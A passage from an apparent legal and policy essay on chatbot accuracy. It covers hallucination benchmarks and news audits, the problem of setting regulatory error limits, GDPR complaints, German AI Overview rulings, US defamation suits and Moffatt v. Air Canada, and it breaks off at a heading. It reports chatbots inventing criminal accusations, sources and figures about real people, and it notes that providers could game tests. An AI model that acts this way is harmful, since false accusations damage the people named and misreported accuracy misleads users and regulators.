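A chatbot's measured error rate depends heavily on the denominator. In a 2025 comparison, Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 at high effort, against 16% and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. That hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer, and by this measure GPT-5 looks about three times worse. But these figures imply that, leaving partially correct answers aside, 56% of the answers GPT-5 gave were wrong, compared with 58%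 for Haiku, so an answer from GPT-5 was slightly more trustworthy.

### Audits of news answers

AA-Omniscience tests models, without search, on questions with one short answer. Audits of finished products are closer to everyday use, but they define errors differently.

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of how chatbots answer news questions with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages with common news questions, such as whether Donald Trump could run for a third term. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, says journalists reviewed 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

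The study found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, but that figure includes problems with sourcing, context, and separating opinion from fact, as well as inaccuracy. According to beSpacific's summary of the results, *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, 20% of answers had major accuracy issues, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. A regulator could therefore cite the study for an error rate of 20% or 45%, depending on whether a bad citation counts as an error.

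The BBC's first round, published in February 2025, found significant issues in more than half of answers. Results were somewhat better in the second round, but the EBU warns against comparing the two directly. The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), but no later round appears to have followed, and providers have since replaced the tested models.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, instead tests whether chatbots repeat claims known to be false. Each round uses ten such claims from recent news. NewsGuard has usually asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, with a question that assumes the claim is true, and as someone who wants to spread it. The average across all three is therefore not the error rate an ordinary user would encounter.

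In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. NewsGuard itself considers this an important reason for the increase. The trend looks quite different depending on how one counts refusals:

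| Measure | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, as a share of all prompts | 18% | 35% |
| False claims, as a share of prompts answered | 26% | 35% |
| False claims or no answer, as a share of all prompts | 49% | 35% |

The first measure nearly doubles, the second rises by about a third and the last falls. NewsGuard has also used the last measure, which counts a non-response as a failure. Its *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots in seven languages and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. AA-Omniscience, by contrast, treats abstention as neutral.

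NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that the rate was a little over 28% across 11 chatbots by January 2026. NewsGuard repeated the test in May with ten new claims, but releases the full results only to people who fill in a form. In August, NPR and two NewsGuard researchers tested chatbots with 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. NPR found that the chatbots did surprisingly well, but that some search engines' AI summaries warranted more caution.

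### The 91% figure for Google's overviews

Oumi's study became widely known for finding that Google's overviews were right 91% of the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the study covered 4,326 searches in two rounds, one in October 2025 and the other in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% in the first round to 91% in the second.

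According to Webb's original account, the detailed results for Gemini 3 rest on 1,609 of those questions. Oumi left out overviews whose links did not lead to a specific passage it could find. GPT-5 judged whether each overview answered the question, and HallOumi++ judged whether its sources supported it. An overview that answered the question counted as correct even if it contained a false detail about something else.

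The reported decline in sourcing rests on far fewer questions, just the 158 that Oumi could compare between versions. The Decoder writes that 56% of correct answers could not be verified from the links with Gemini 3, up from 37% with Gemini 2. In Webb's diagram, these are shares of all 158 questions, including those that the overviews got wrong. The share of correct answers that could not be verified rose from about 42% to about 60%.

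Google objected that SimpleQA does not resemble ordinary searches and contains some wrong reference answers. It prefers a corrected version with about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other. Even that small difference in accuracy is large compared with a model's error rate. If the true error rate were 6% instead of 9%, a third of the reported errors would disappear.

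Google also argues that it is unfair to judge a search engine on questions people rarely ask. It has a point, because many searches are for a website or the weather. Oumi tested overviews on difficult factual questions, so its results are weak evidence of how they perform on the average search.

### Small error rates at large scale

News reports nevertheless applied the 9% error rate to all of Google's traffic. Search Engine Land notes that Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year and concludes that tens of millions of answers may be wrong every hour. If every search produced an overview, a 9% error rate would mean 450 billion wrong answers a year, or about 51 million an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives a maximum of 225 billion a year, exactly half that figure, which would fit if half of all searches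 produced an overview.

A much lower error rate would still produce many false answers. Suppose a billion people each ask a chatbot one factual question a day and always get an answer:

| Share of answers that are false | False answers per day | False answers per year | Chance that a given user gets at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 3.65 billion | 97% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 365 million | 31% |
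| 0.01% | 100,000 | 36.5 million | 4% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − e)³⁶⁵, where e is the error rate, and assumes that errors are independent. At an error rate of 0.01%, few users would get a false answer in a given year, and the chatbot would be more reliable than most reference works. Its provider would still commit 100,000 breaches a day under a duty of result. To allow such a product, a regulator would have to permit an error rate above zero.

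### Choosing a number for a rule

The simplest rule would cap a published measure, but the choice of measure can change which models are banned. A 25% limit on the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate would ban Model A and permit Model B. A 10% limit on the share of given answers that are wrong would do the opposite. The second limit better fits the purpose of an accuracy duty because it concerns the statements users receive.

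A provider could meet that limit by having the chatbot answer only the easiest questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their net score. A model that declined every question would have scored 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested. The limit would therefore need a companion rule on abstention, which could require a chatbot to answer a minimum share of questions, much as China's national standard limits refusals.

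The choice of test matters even more. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours of launch. The same model's rate on AA-Omniscience was 51%. These figures don't contradict each other because they measure different things, but a provider free to choose its own test could easily comply with an accuracy duty.

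A law that named one test would soon need revising. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis cut AA-Omniscience to 3,000 questions, removing those that had become too easy and correcting others. Most models' net scores fell, although the models had not changed. Under a fixed legal limit, that revision could have put some providers in breach. Artificial Analysis warns in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, so the rise from GPT-6 Astra's 51% in September to GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% in November does not show that OpenAI's models got worse.

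Keeping the same questions for years would avoid this problem but give providers time to train their models on them. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, the average net score on the two groups differed by only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that providers have trained on the public questions. Providers might have more reason to do so if a bad score could lead to a fine.

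Providers could also dispute the grading. The current version of AA-Omniscience uses GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to grade both OpenAI's models and its competitors'. That may be acceptable for a ranking, but a competitor facing a fine would surely challenge it. Providers could also object that partially correct answers do not count as hallucinations. A model could lower its hallucination rate by rounding figures or giving a decade instead of a year, without answering more questions correctly.

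Small samples also make measured error rates imprecise. NewsGuard gives each chatbot about 30 prompts, covering ten claims in three ways each. If a chatbot fails 28% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 44%. Confirming a low error rate requires a much larger sample. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is false, an examiner would need about 3,000 answers with no errors, because a chatbot with an error rate of one in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of achieving that (0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

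A regulator could meet these demands for a narrow service. A chatbot that gives the doses of common medicines answers a limited range of questions, and pharmacists could write several thousand of them, keep them secret and mark the replies. The rule could then allow at most one wrong dose per 1,000 answers and require the chatbot to answer at least 90% of the questions. Setting both figures would require weighing the harm of a wrong dose against the harm of no answer, but their meaning would be clear.

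To measure a general chatbot's error rate, someone would first have to decide how many of the test questions should cover medicine, law, news or obscure history. That decision could change the measured rate more than a year of technical progress would. Each provider would have grounds for preferring a different mix, because their users ask different things.

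## False statements about named people: data protection and defamation

If a chatbot falsely calls someone a murderer, that person can complain without knowing the chatbot's overall error rate, because a court or regulator can check that statement against the facts. Data protection law in Europe and defamation law in most countries work this way, and they impose the strongest accuracy duties that chatbot providers currently have. Both protect the people the statements are about, and defamation law also protects companies. Neither is designed to help readers who believe false statements about other subjects.

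### Accuracy under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable living person. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Under the right to rectification in Article 16, people can demand that a controller correct false data about them.

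Personal data can be inaccurate without being damaging. A chatbot that overstates a historian's age by ten years has produced inaccurate personal data, just as it would if it invented a forgery conviction.

Belgium's regulator reads "every reasonable step" as a duty of means. The right to rectification is closer to a duty of result, because once someone shows that data about them is wrong, the controller must correct it.

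Under Article 5(1)(d), accuracy also depends on the purpose of the data. For example, a hospital may keep a record of a mistaken diagnosis because the record accurately shows what the doctor believed at the time. A chatbot provider could similarly argue that its system exists to generate plausible text, so an invented biography is not inaccurate for that purpose.

The ChatGPT taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considered this argument in May 2024. It accepted that OpenAI processes data to train ChatGPT, not necessarily to supply accurate facts, and that a system based on probabilities may make things up. But it thought users were likely to take statements about people as fact, and concluded that the accuracy principle still applies. It thought warnings about made-up output were useful for transparency but not enough to meet that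 principle. It also rejected technical impossibility as an excuse for a breach.

These views were preliminary, and the taskforce didn't explain how a provider could comply. They are still much stricter than the Hangzhou Internet Court's approach to warnings and technical limits.

### The complaints against OpenAI

The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two complaints about false output from ChatGPT. It filed the first in Austria in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block answers about the person, but that would also have blocked accurate information. Birthdays are the standard example in Kalai and colleagues' theory of why models guess, so errors like this can be expected to recur.

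The second complaint concerns a far more serious falsehood about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no public profile. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025), when Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself by name, it falsely answered that he had murdered two sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. But it also correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, so a neighbour who read the answer would have known whom it was about and had some reason to believe it.

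noyb (2025) complained to the Norwegian regulator, Datatilsynet, on 20 March 2025, and relied on Article 5(1)(d). Its lawyer argued that people have a right to have false data changed and that "a tiny disclaimer" does not replace that right, in remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The taskforce's view of warnings supports this argument. If a regulator agreed, the penalty could be up to 4% of OpenAI's worldwide annual turnover.

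By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when people asked about someone, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb filed anyway because the false association might still be in the underlying model. According to its case page, noyb demands that OpenAI delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model (train it further) to eliminate inaccurate results.

### Why deleting an answer does not correct the model

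ChatGPT composes each answer afresh from a very large set of numbers fixed during training. It has no entry for Holmen that OpenAI could edit, as a company could edit a false entry in a customer database. If OpenAI deletes the conversation in which the accusation appeared, it removes a record of the answer but does not change those numbers.

OpenAI has other options, though each leaves part of the problem in place:

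| Measure | What it achieves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the stored conversation | Nobody can reread that answer | The model can generate the accusation again |
| Block the name | ChatGPT stops writing about Holmen | Accurate information disappears too, and so does information about anyone with the same name |
| Search the web first | The answer draws on real pages | The model may invent a biography when it does not search or finds nothing |
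| Train the model on corrected answers | The accusation becomes less likely | A differently worded question may still produce it, and other answers may change |

Blocking a person's name prevents a chatbot from making true statements about them as well as false ones. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names. One belonged to the American law professor whom it had once falsely included in a list of sexual harassers. The block stopped the false accusation but also prevented ChatGPT from discussing the professor's books.

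It is also hard to verify that a correction has stopped a model from ever repeating a falsehood. If the model still produces the accusation in 2% of its answers about Holmen, an inspector who asks the question 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it (0.98⁵⁰). More tests would help, but only for the wordings the inspector tries. noyb also demands, more broadly, that OpenAI eliminate inaccurate results, which nobody knows how to do in a general chatbot.

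Regulators also disagree about whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models do not store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs, not to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board said instead, in December 2024, that whether a model is anonymous has to be judged case by case. A reliable output filter might be enough to protect Holmen on Hamburg's reading, but he has a better argument for having the model changed if it does contain personal data.

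### Where the European complaints stand

No regulator appears to have decided either of noyb's complaints. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, Austria's authority concluded in September 2024 that the birthday case was not for it alone to handle, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The Irish regulator had also taken the lead on Holmen's complaint by June 2025, because OpenAI has its EU headquarters in Dublin. In November 2026, noyb still listed that complaint as pending, 20 months after filing it.

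Enforcement once looked likely to move faster. Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT in quick succession, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The Polish investigation followed a complaint by security researcher Lukasz Olejnik about invented biographical details.

The best-known penalty is the €15 million fine that Italy's regulator imposed on OpenAI in December 2024. It had little to do with false answers and was mainly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis, failing to inform people properly, not reporting a data breach and lacking age checks. An Italian court annulled the fine in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds. Neither decision settled what the accuracy principle requires of a chatbot, so the GDPR's duty is strict as written but largely untested.

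### The Munich judgment on AI Overviews

Companies cannot rely on the GDPR's accuracy rules because the law protects only natural persons. Two Munich publishers, one a subsidiary of the other, therefore relied on German civil law when Google's AI Overviews associated them with fraud.

In January 2026, someone typed the shop's name into Google. Autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". The resulting overview began by confirming that the business was known for dubious practices. It linked the publishers to companies that trap customers in unwanted subscriptions, described how the supposed scam worked and advised readers on what to do. A second search six days later produced a similar overview, which added that the business charged people for services after phone calls that had never taken place. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

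The publishers' lawyer emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the lawyer then used. A search on 10 February still brought up much the same accusations. Google asked for more information on 24 February. Later versions of the overview included a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

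On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court, granted most of the injunction the publishers had requested. Google may not repeat the listed statements, and each violation can cost it up to €250,000. The ruling is interim relief, which a court can grant quickly on sworn statements and documents, without taking the full evidence a final judgment requires.

#### Why the court treated the overview as Google's own statement

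German law treats someone who directly causes an interference more strictly than someone who contributes to it. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains that courts have long treated search engines as contributors, which become liable only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed this for search results in 2018. It reasoned that the internet would be unusable without search engines, and that an operator has no contact with the authors of the pages it finds and cannot investigate their claims. Google asked for the same treatment for its overviews.

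The Munich court refused and held Google directly responsible. PPC Land, a news site on digital marketing, identifies three grounds in the reasoning.

One was that the overview, unlike search results made up of links and short extracts, answered the question with a "yes", summarised the material in its own words and arranged it under headings that appeared in none of the sources. Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms, so it was responsible for the text.

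The court gave most weight to the fact that the overview contained claims found on none of the linked pages. No source connected the publishers to the subscription companies or accused them of frequently changing their names, so Google was not simply passing on what third parties had written.

The remaining ground was that the publishers needed a way to defend themselves. They could not sue the owners of the linked pages over statements those pages did not contain. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be answerable for a false accusation that took some investigation to disprove.

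The second ground makes the judgment narrower than some headlines suggested. An overview that accurately summarised a defamatory newspaper article would be a harder case, because the accusation would exist elsewhere and the victim could sue the newspaper. The court's remarks about wording and structure would still count against Google, but its main reason would not apply. Oumi's figures suggest that unsupported claims are common in Google's overviews, so many future cases may resemble the publishers' case.

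The court also thought Google could check its overviews more easily than ordinary search results. Google can compare an overview with the pages it is based on, much as the claim-by-claim checkers described earlier do, without having to find out whether someone else's web page is true. Such a check would have caught the link to the subscription companies.

#### "Users can check the links"

Google argued at the hearing that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check what it says. The court accepted that this might be true but held that it made no difference. German press law has long taken account of readers who look only at the front page. If a headline makes a complete statement, the publisher is liable for it even when the article inside would correct it. The court applied this rule to overviews because readers can understand them without opening any link.

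It added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone knew they had to check each link themselves. Google's defence relied on people doing this checking, even though it presented the feature as a way to save them effort.

The judges noted that the overviews contained no indication that they might be unreliable, so a provider could try adding a prominent warning to each accusation. It is uncertain whether this would work, because the court's general rule was that an author usually remains liable for a statement even if further research could disprove it.

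#### Facts, opinions and the burden of proof

Some of the statements were opinions under German law, including the claim that the publishers were known for dubious practices. The law normally gives opinions wide protection, even harsh or badly reasoned ones. The court did not protect this one because it rested mainly on the false connection to the subscription companies. The court also gave less weight to Google's interest in expressing the opinion, because an algorithm had produced it and nobody at Google held it as a conviction.

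The burden of proof shifts for damaging statements of fact, so Google had to prove that the publishers had failed to answer the telephone and to unlock digital content that customers had paid for. It offered customer reviews from rating sites, but the court found these insufficient because the sites don't verify reviews and Google had not checked them either. The court therefore treated the accusations as untrue for the purposes of the case, although nobody had established that every unhappy customer was wrong.

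This goes further than a ban on demonstrably false statements. If a statement would damage someone's reputation, the provider needs evidence that it is true, and in practice must withhold the statement without it. The LLMPEDIA audit suggested that allowing only confirmed statements would severely restrict a chatbot's output as a whole. German law applies a similar rule to a much smaller class of statements, where mistakes do more harm.

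Two of the publishers' claims failed. The overview had mentioned cooperation with a debt collector, which the court did not consider damaging enough to shift the burden of proof. The publishers therefore had to show that it was false, but their sworn statement did not address it. They also objected to a statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, but neither overview said this. Readers might have drawn that conclusion, but a court cannot forbid an opinion that readers form unless the text forces a factual conclusion on them. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs.

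#### How strict the duty is

A German court can order someone to stop an interference without finding them at fault, so the publishers did not need to show that Google was careless or knew the overview was false. The good design of Google's system was also no defence. In this respect the order resembles a duty of result.

The court considered it possible that a provider's duty to check a particular statement might begin only once somebody complains, but it didn't have to decide because the publishers had complained twice. If later courts adopt that limit, a provider will be able to publish a false accusation until the victim finds it and objects. The court rejected Google's proposal to limit the duty to obvious violations.

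Google also pointed out that the disputed texts no longer appeared. The court replied that the algorithms might generate them again and that Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did. As in Holmen's complaint, the disappearance of one false answer does not guarantee that the next will be correct. German law leaves Google to work out how to prevent a repeat. If the statements do reappear, the court can fine Google only if it was at fault, so even under this injunction it would not be fined for an error that no reasonable precaution could have prevented.

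Google announced in June that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). No appeal decision appears to have been issued by December 2026. Because the ruling grants interim relief, an appeal could go to Munich's higher regional court but not to the Federal Court of Justice.

### Other German rulings

Before the Munich court considered the question, a Frankfurt court had accepted in September 2025 that a false AI Overview could in principle be unlawful. That case, which PPC Land describes as a surgeon's lawsuit, rested on competition law and the idea that Google might be obstructing a business. It failed because the court decided that the overview, read as a whole, was not false, whereas the publishers in Munich had a clear falsehood that Google could not defend.

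Two weeks later, a Hamburg court applied the law of personality rights to X's chatbot, Grok, which had claimed that the campaign group Campact received public money. The court issued an interim order against Grok's provider. The decision matters for chatbots that are not part of a search engine, because they cannot claim a search engine's privileges.

Days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for the provider in LG Berlin II (2026), rejecting a perfume company's application over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents. The two rulings do not directly contradict each other, because the perfume company relied on trademark and competition law, whereas the publishers in Munich complained of false accusations against their businesses. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison, presents the cases as two sides of an emerging debate.

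| Court and date | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 10 September 2025 | Competition law | Liability possible in principle, but the overview was not false |
| Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | Personality rights | Interim order against a chatbot's provider |
| Hamm, 12 May 2026 | Unfair-competition law | A comparable duty, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice allowed |
| Munich, 28 May 2026 | Company's personality rights | Most of the requested injunction granted |
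| Berlin, 1 June 2026 | Trademark and competition law | Application rejected |

Vetrugno sees these courts as converging on the view that a company is responsible for what its generative system produces. The Berlin result and the interim status of the Munich and Hamburg orders are reasons for some caution about that view. The Hamm case is the most likely to produce an authoritative answer, though a ruling based on unfair competition would not necessarily settle what providers owe to the victims of false accusations.

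### Fault in American defamation law

An American who sues over a false statement usually has to show that the publisher was at fault, and the degree of fault required depends on who is suing. A public figure must prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court set this standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, and ten years later it held that even private individuals must prove at least negligence in cases of public concern. These requirements come from the constitutional protection of free speech, so states cannot abolish them.

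#### Walters v. OpenAI

*Walters v. OpenAI*, decided by a court in Georgia in May 2025, shows how difficult it can be for the subject of a hallucination to win a defamation claim. Mark Walters hosts a radio programme about gun rights. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT wrote that the lawsuit accused Walters, who had no part in the case, of embezzling the organisation's money.

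Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings about mistakes, and ChatGPT had at one point told him that it could not open the link he gave it. He found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

The judge decided for OpenAI without a trial, on several grounds that would each have been enough. Given the warnings and what Riehl knew, a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. Walters had also failed to show negligence. OpenAI produced evidence of its efforts to reduce errors and warn users, while Walters offered none about what a careful company would have done differently. Walters argued that releasing a system known to make mistakes was negligent in itself, but the judge thought this would amount to liability without fault.

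The claim of actual malice failed too, because nobody at OpenAI had known about the statement or had reason to doubt it. Walters also had not suffered any loss.

The Georgia court's reasoning about warnings is almost the opposite of the Munich court's, partly because the facts differed. Riehl was a journalist who had been warned, distrusted the answer and checked it, whereas the Munich court had in mind a casual user who reads a self-contained summary at the top of a search page. The Georgia judgment would be less convincing if applied to someone who had lost a job because an employer believed a chatbot. The finding on fault would still be an obstacle to that person's claim, because the employer's belief is not evidence of how carefully OpenAI built the system.

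#### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further. He learned in December 2023 that Bard, then Google's chatbot, had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He complained publicly on X and then corresponded with a Google employee, who wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck's lawyers contacted Google's legal department in July and August 2025. Over the following two months, Starbuck alleges, Google's AI tools produced 22 more false statements, including accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google does not claim that any of them are true.

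In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage the judge must assume that Starbuck's factual allegations are true and ask whether it is reasonably conceivable that he could win, which is a lower standard than in federal court. The ruling does not mean that Google defamed anyone.

Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements, which matters because a statement that nobody else sees cannot damage a reputation. Adams found Starbuck's allegations sufficient. Two people had approached Starbuck about false claims they had received from Google's AI, and Starbuck also cited a figure of 2,843,917 users who had supposedly received them.

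That figure came from the AI itself. Google objected that Starbuck could not treat the system as a source of fabrications and then trust it about its own audience. The objection is strong because a chatbot composes answers about its usage the same way as any other answer. Unless it has access to Google's logs, a number as exact as 2,843,917 is likely another hallucination. Google's records should settle the matter once the two sides exchange evidence.

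Starbuck's evidence of actual malice has the same weakness. Google's AI allegedly generated statements that it was deliberately biased to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not rule out, before any evidence was available, that an AI tool could understand its own programming. A user can easily get such statements from a chatbot by asking leading questions about bias. Starbuck's repeated complaints are much better evidence of actual malice.

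#### Whose state of mind counts

Actual malice depends on what somebody knew or suspected. In *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court looked for that state of mind in the people at the newspaper responsible for the publication. When a newspaper prints a false story, lawyers can question the reporter and read the editor's emails. Nobody at Google or OpenAI reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, so no employee is in the reporter's position.

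A court could in theory examine the model instead and treat low confidence in an answer as recklessness. Even leaving aside whether a model has beliefs, this test would perversely expose a provider to liability if its model was well calibrated and assigned low confidence to a false statement, but not if its model was poorly calibrated and assigned the same statement high confidence.

Courts could also consider what the company knew about its system in general. Every provider knows that its chatbot will make false statements about some people. If that knowledge were enough to prove recklessness, every hallucination about a public figure would meet the standard, and the fault requirement would disappear. For this reason, the Georgia judge rejected the equivalent argument about negligence.

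A complaint from the victim provides a stronger basis for liability. Once Google's staff have read that a particular statement is false, leaving the system unchanged begins to look like a choice. Walters did not complain to OpenAI before suing, while Starbuck alleges that he warned Google for nearly two years.

Notice also has limits, because a model can keep generating new false accusations. Adams did not know which falsehoods Starbuck's lawyers had identified to Google, since neither side had filed the letters. If the lawyers complained about a supposed link to a white supremacist, Google may not have known that its AI would later generate a false claim about a criminal conviction. Starbuck could answer that Google at least knew its system was unreliable about him and could have stopped it from discussing him until the problem was fixed. A court that accepted this argument would in effect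 require providers to block names on request, with the drawbacks already described.

The three best-documented cases differ in several respects at once:

| | Walters v. OpenAI | Starbuck v. Google | Munich publishers v. Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier complaint to the company | None | Repeated, from 2023 | Twice, in February 2026 |
| Effect of warnings | Helped OpenAI | Not yet decided | "Check the links" rejected as a defence |
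| Must the claimant prove fault? | Yes | Yes | Not for an injunction |
| Remedy at stake | Damages | Damages | An order not to repeat the statements |
| Stage reached | Judgment for OpenAI | Motion to dismiss denied | Interim injunction, appeal announced |

The legal effect of warnings is still unsettled in the United States. Google mentioned a disclaimer in the Starbuck case, but the judge was working from Starbuck's complaint, which did not refer to one. In a January 2026 brief to a federal court in Illinois, Google argued that its disclaimers mean ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). This argument is awkward for Google because it places the overviews above its search results.

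A lawsuit by James Keene, whose undercover work in a prison for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*, may test similar issues. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports Keene's allegation that in May 2025 Google's AI described him as serving a life sentence and attributed this to Wikipedia, whose article contained no such claim. The system may have confused Keene with the prisoner he was sent to befriend. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Keene has since added statements from 2026, including another about a life sentence, and says they continued long after he told Google they were wrong. If he can prove that, his case will combine an invented source, which was so important in the Munich case, with the kind of notice to the company that was missing in Walters's case.

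### What these laws cannot reach

Data protection and defamation law both need a person or company that the statement is about. A few possible answers to the student who asked about the Treaty of Tordesillas show where the two laws stop:

| False statement | GDPR accuracy | Defamation |
|---|---|---|
| A living historian of the treaty has a conviction for forgery. | Covered | Covered |
| The same historian was born in 1961, when the true year is 1971. | Covered | Normally not, because it does no damage |
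| The historian's publisher runs a subscription scam. | Not covered, because a company is not a natural person | Covered |
| King John II of Portugal died in 1494, when the true year is 1495. | Not covered, because the king is dead | Not covered |
| Spain and Portugal signed the treaty in 1498. | Not covered | Not covered |

The student is most likely to want the answer about the treaty, which is the only one in the table with no subject who could ever have complained. A false claim about a vaccine or an election procedure also has no such subject unless it accuses someone. A false statement about a large group rarely gives a member grounds to complain either, since a claim that historians forge documents identifies no particular historian.

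Competition law occasionally applies more widely. The surgeon in Frankfurt could complain about medical information because it might have harmed a business. But that claim still protected the surgeon's commercial interests, and no one could have brought a claim over a false statement that harmed no competitor.

These laws might still indirectly improve answers about other subjects. If Google checked every overview against its sources to catch invented accusations, it would also catch dates that the sources did not support. But a provider has cheaper ways to protect itself. It can screen answers for accusations against named people, block the names of those who complain, or have its chatbot decline to discuss people who are not famous. These measures would all reduce its liability without making answers about other subjects more accurate.

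## False answers to customers and users: company promises, warnings and negligence

Consumer law and negligence law can protect people who read a chatbot's answers on any subject, but neither imposes a general duty to be accurate. Consumer law forbids businesses to mislead their customers, so a company can break it by understating its chatbot's error rate in advertising or by failing to mention that the chatbot produces made-up information. Negligence law applies when a business fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers a loss as a result, for example by acting on a wrong answer.

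### Air Canada's refund advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for about C$1,640 in total and applied on 17 November. Air Canada refused, because its policy ruled out applications after travel. The chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct rule.

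Moffatt won in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia. The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, for which a claimant has to prove that:

- the company owed them a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- it made the statement negligently;
- they reasonably relied on it;
- they suffered a loss by relying on it.

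Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also found that the link to the correct page did not excuse Air Canada, because he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

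The standard was reasonable care, which is a duty of means, but Rivers applied it strictly. He did not examine how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, and the airline offered no evidence about it. A company with good testing records might do better. The wrong answer may not have been a hallucination. Moffatt used the chatbot nearly three weeks before ChatGPT was released, and the chatbot could have been repeating a badly written script.

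The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages were roughly what Moffatt would have saved if the chatbot had been right, so the airline in effect had to honour the chatbot's answer. The tribunal made two C$10 errors in its calculation, and the damages should have been C$670.88.

The case is famous but carries little legal weight. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal academics, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The decision also leaves open whether a contract term could have protected the airline, because Air Canada relied on its conditions of carriage but never gave the tribunal the text. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a business-news overview from July, still treats the decision as the moment when companies' legal exposure became clear.

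The Hangzhou court, by contrast, refused to hold a provider to its chatbot's promise of compensation. One difference is that Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own fares, so the airline could make the answer true by paying the refund. The company behind Liang's chatbot had no control over where a university put its campus.

### The error rate that Pieces advertised

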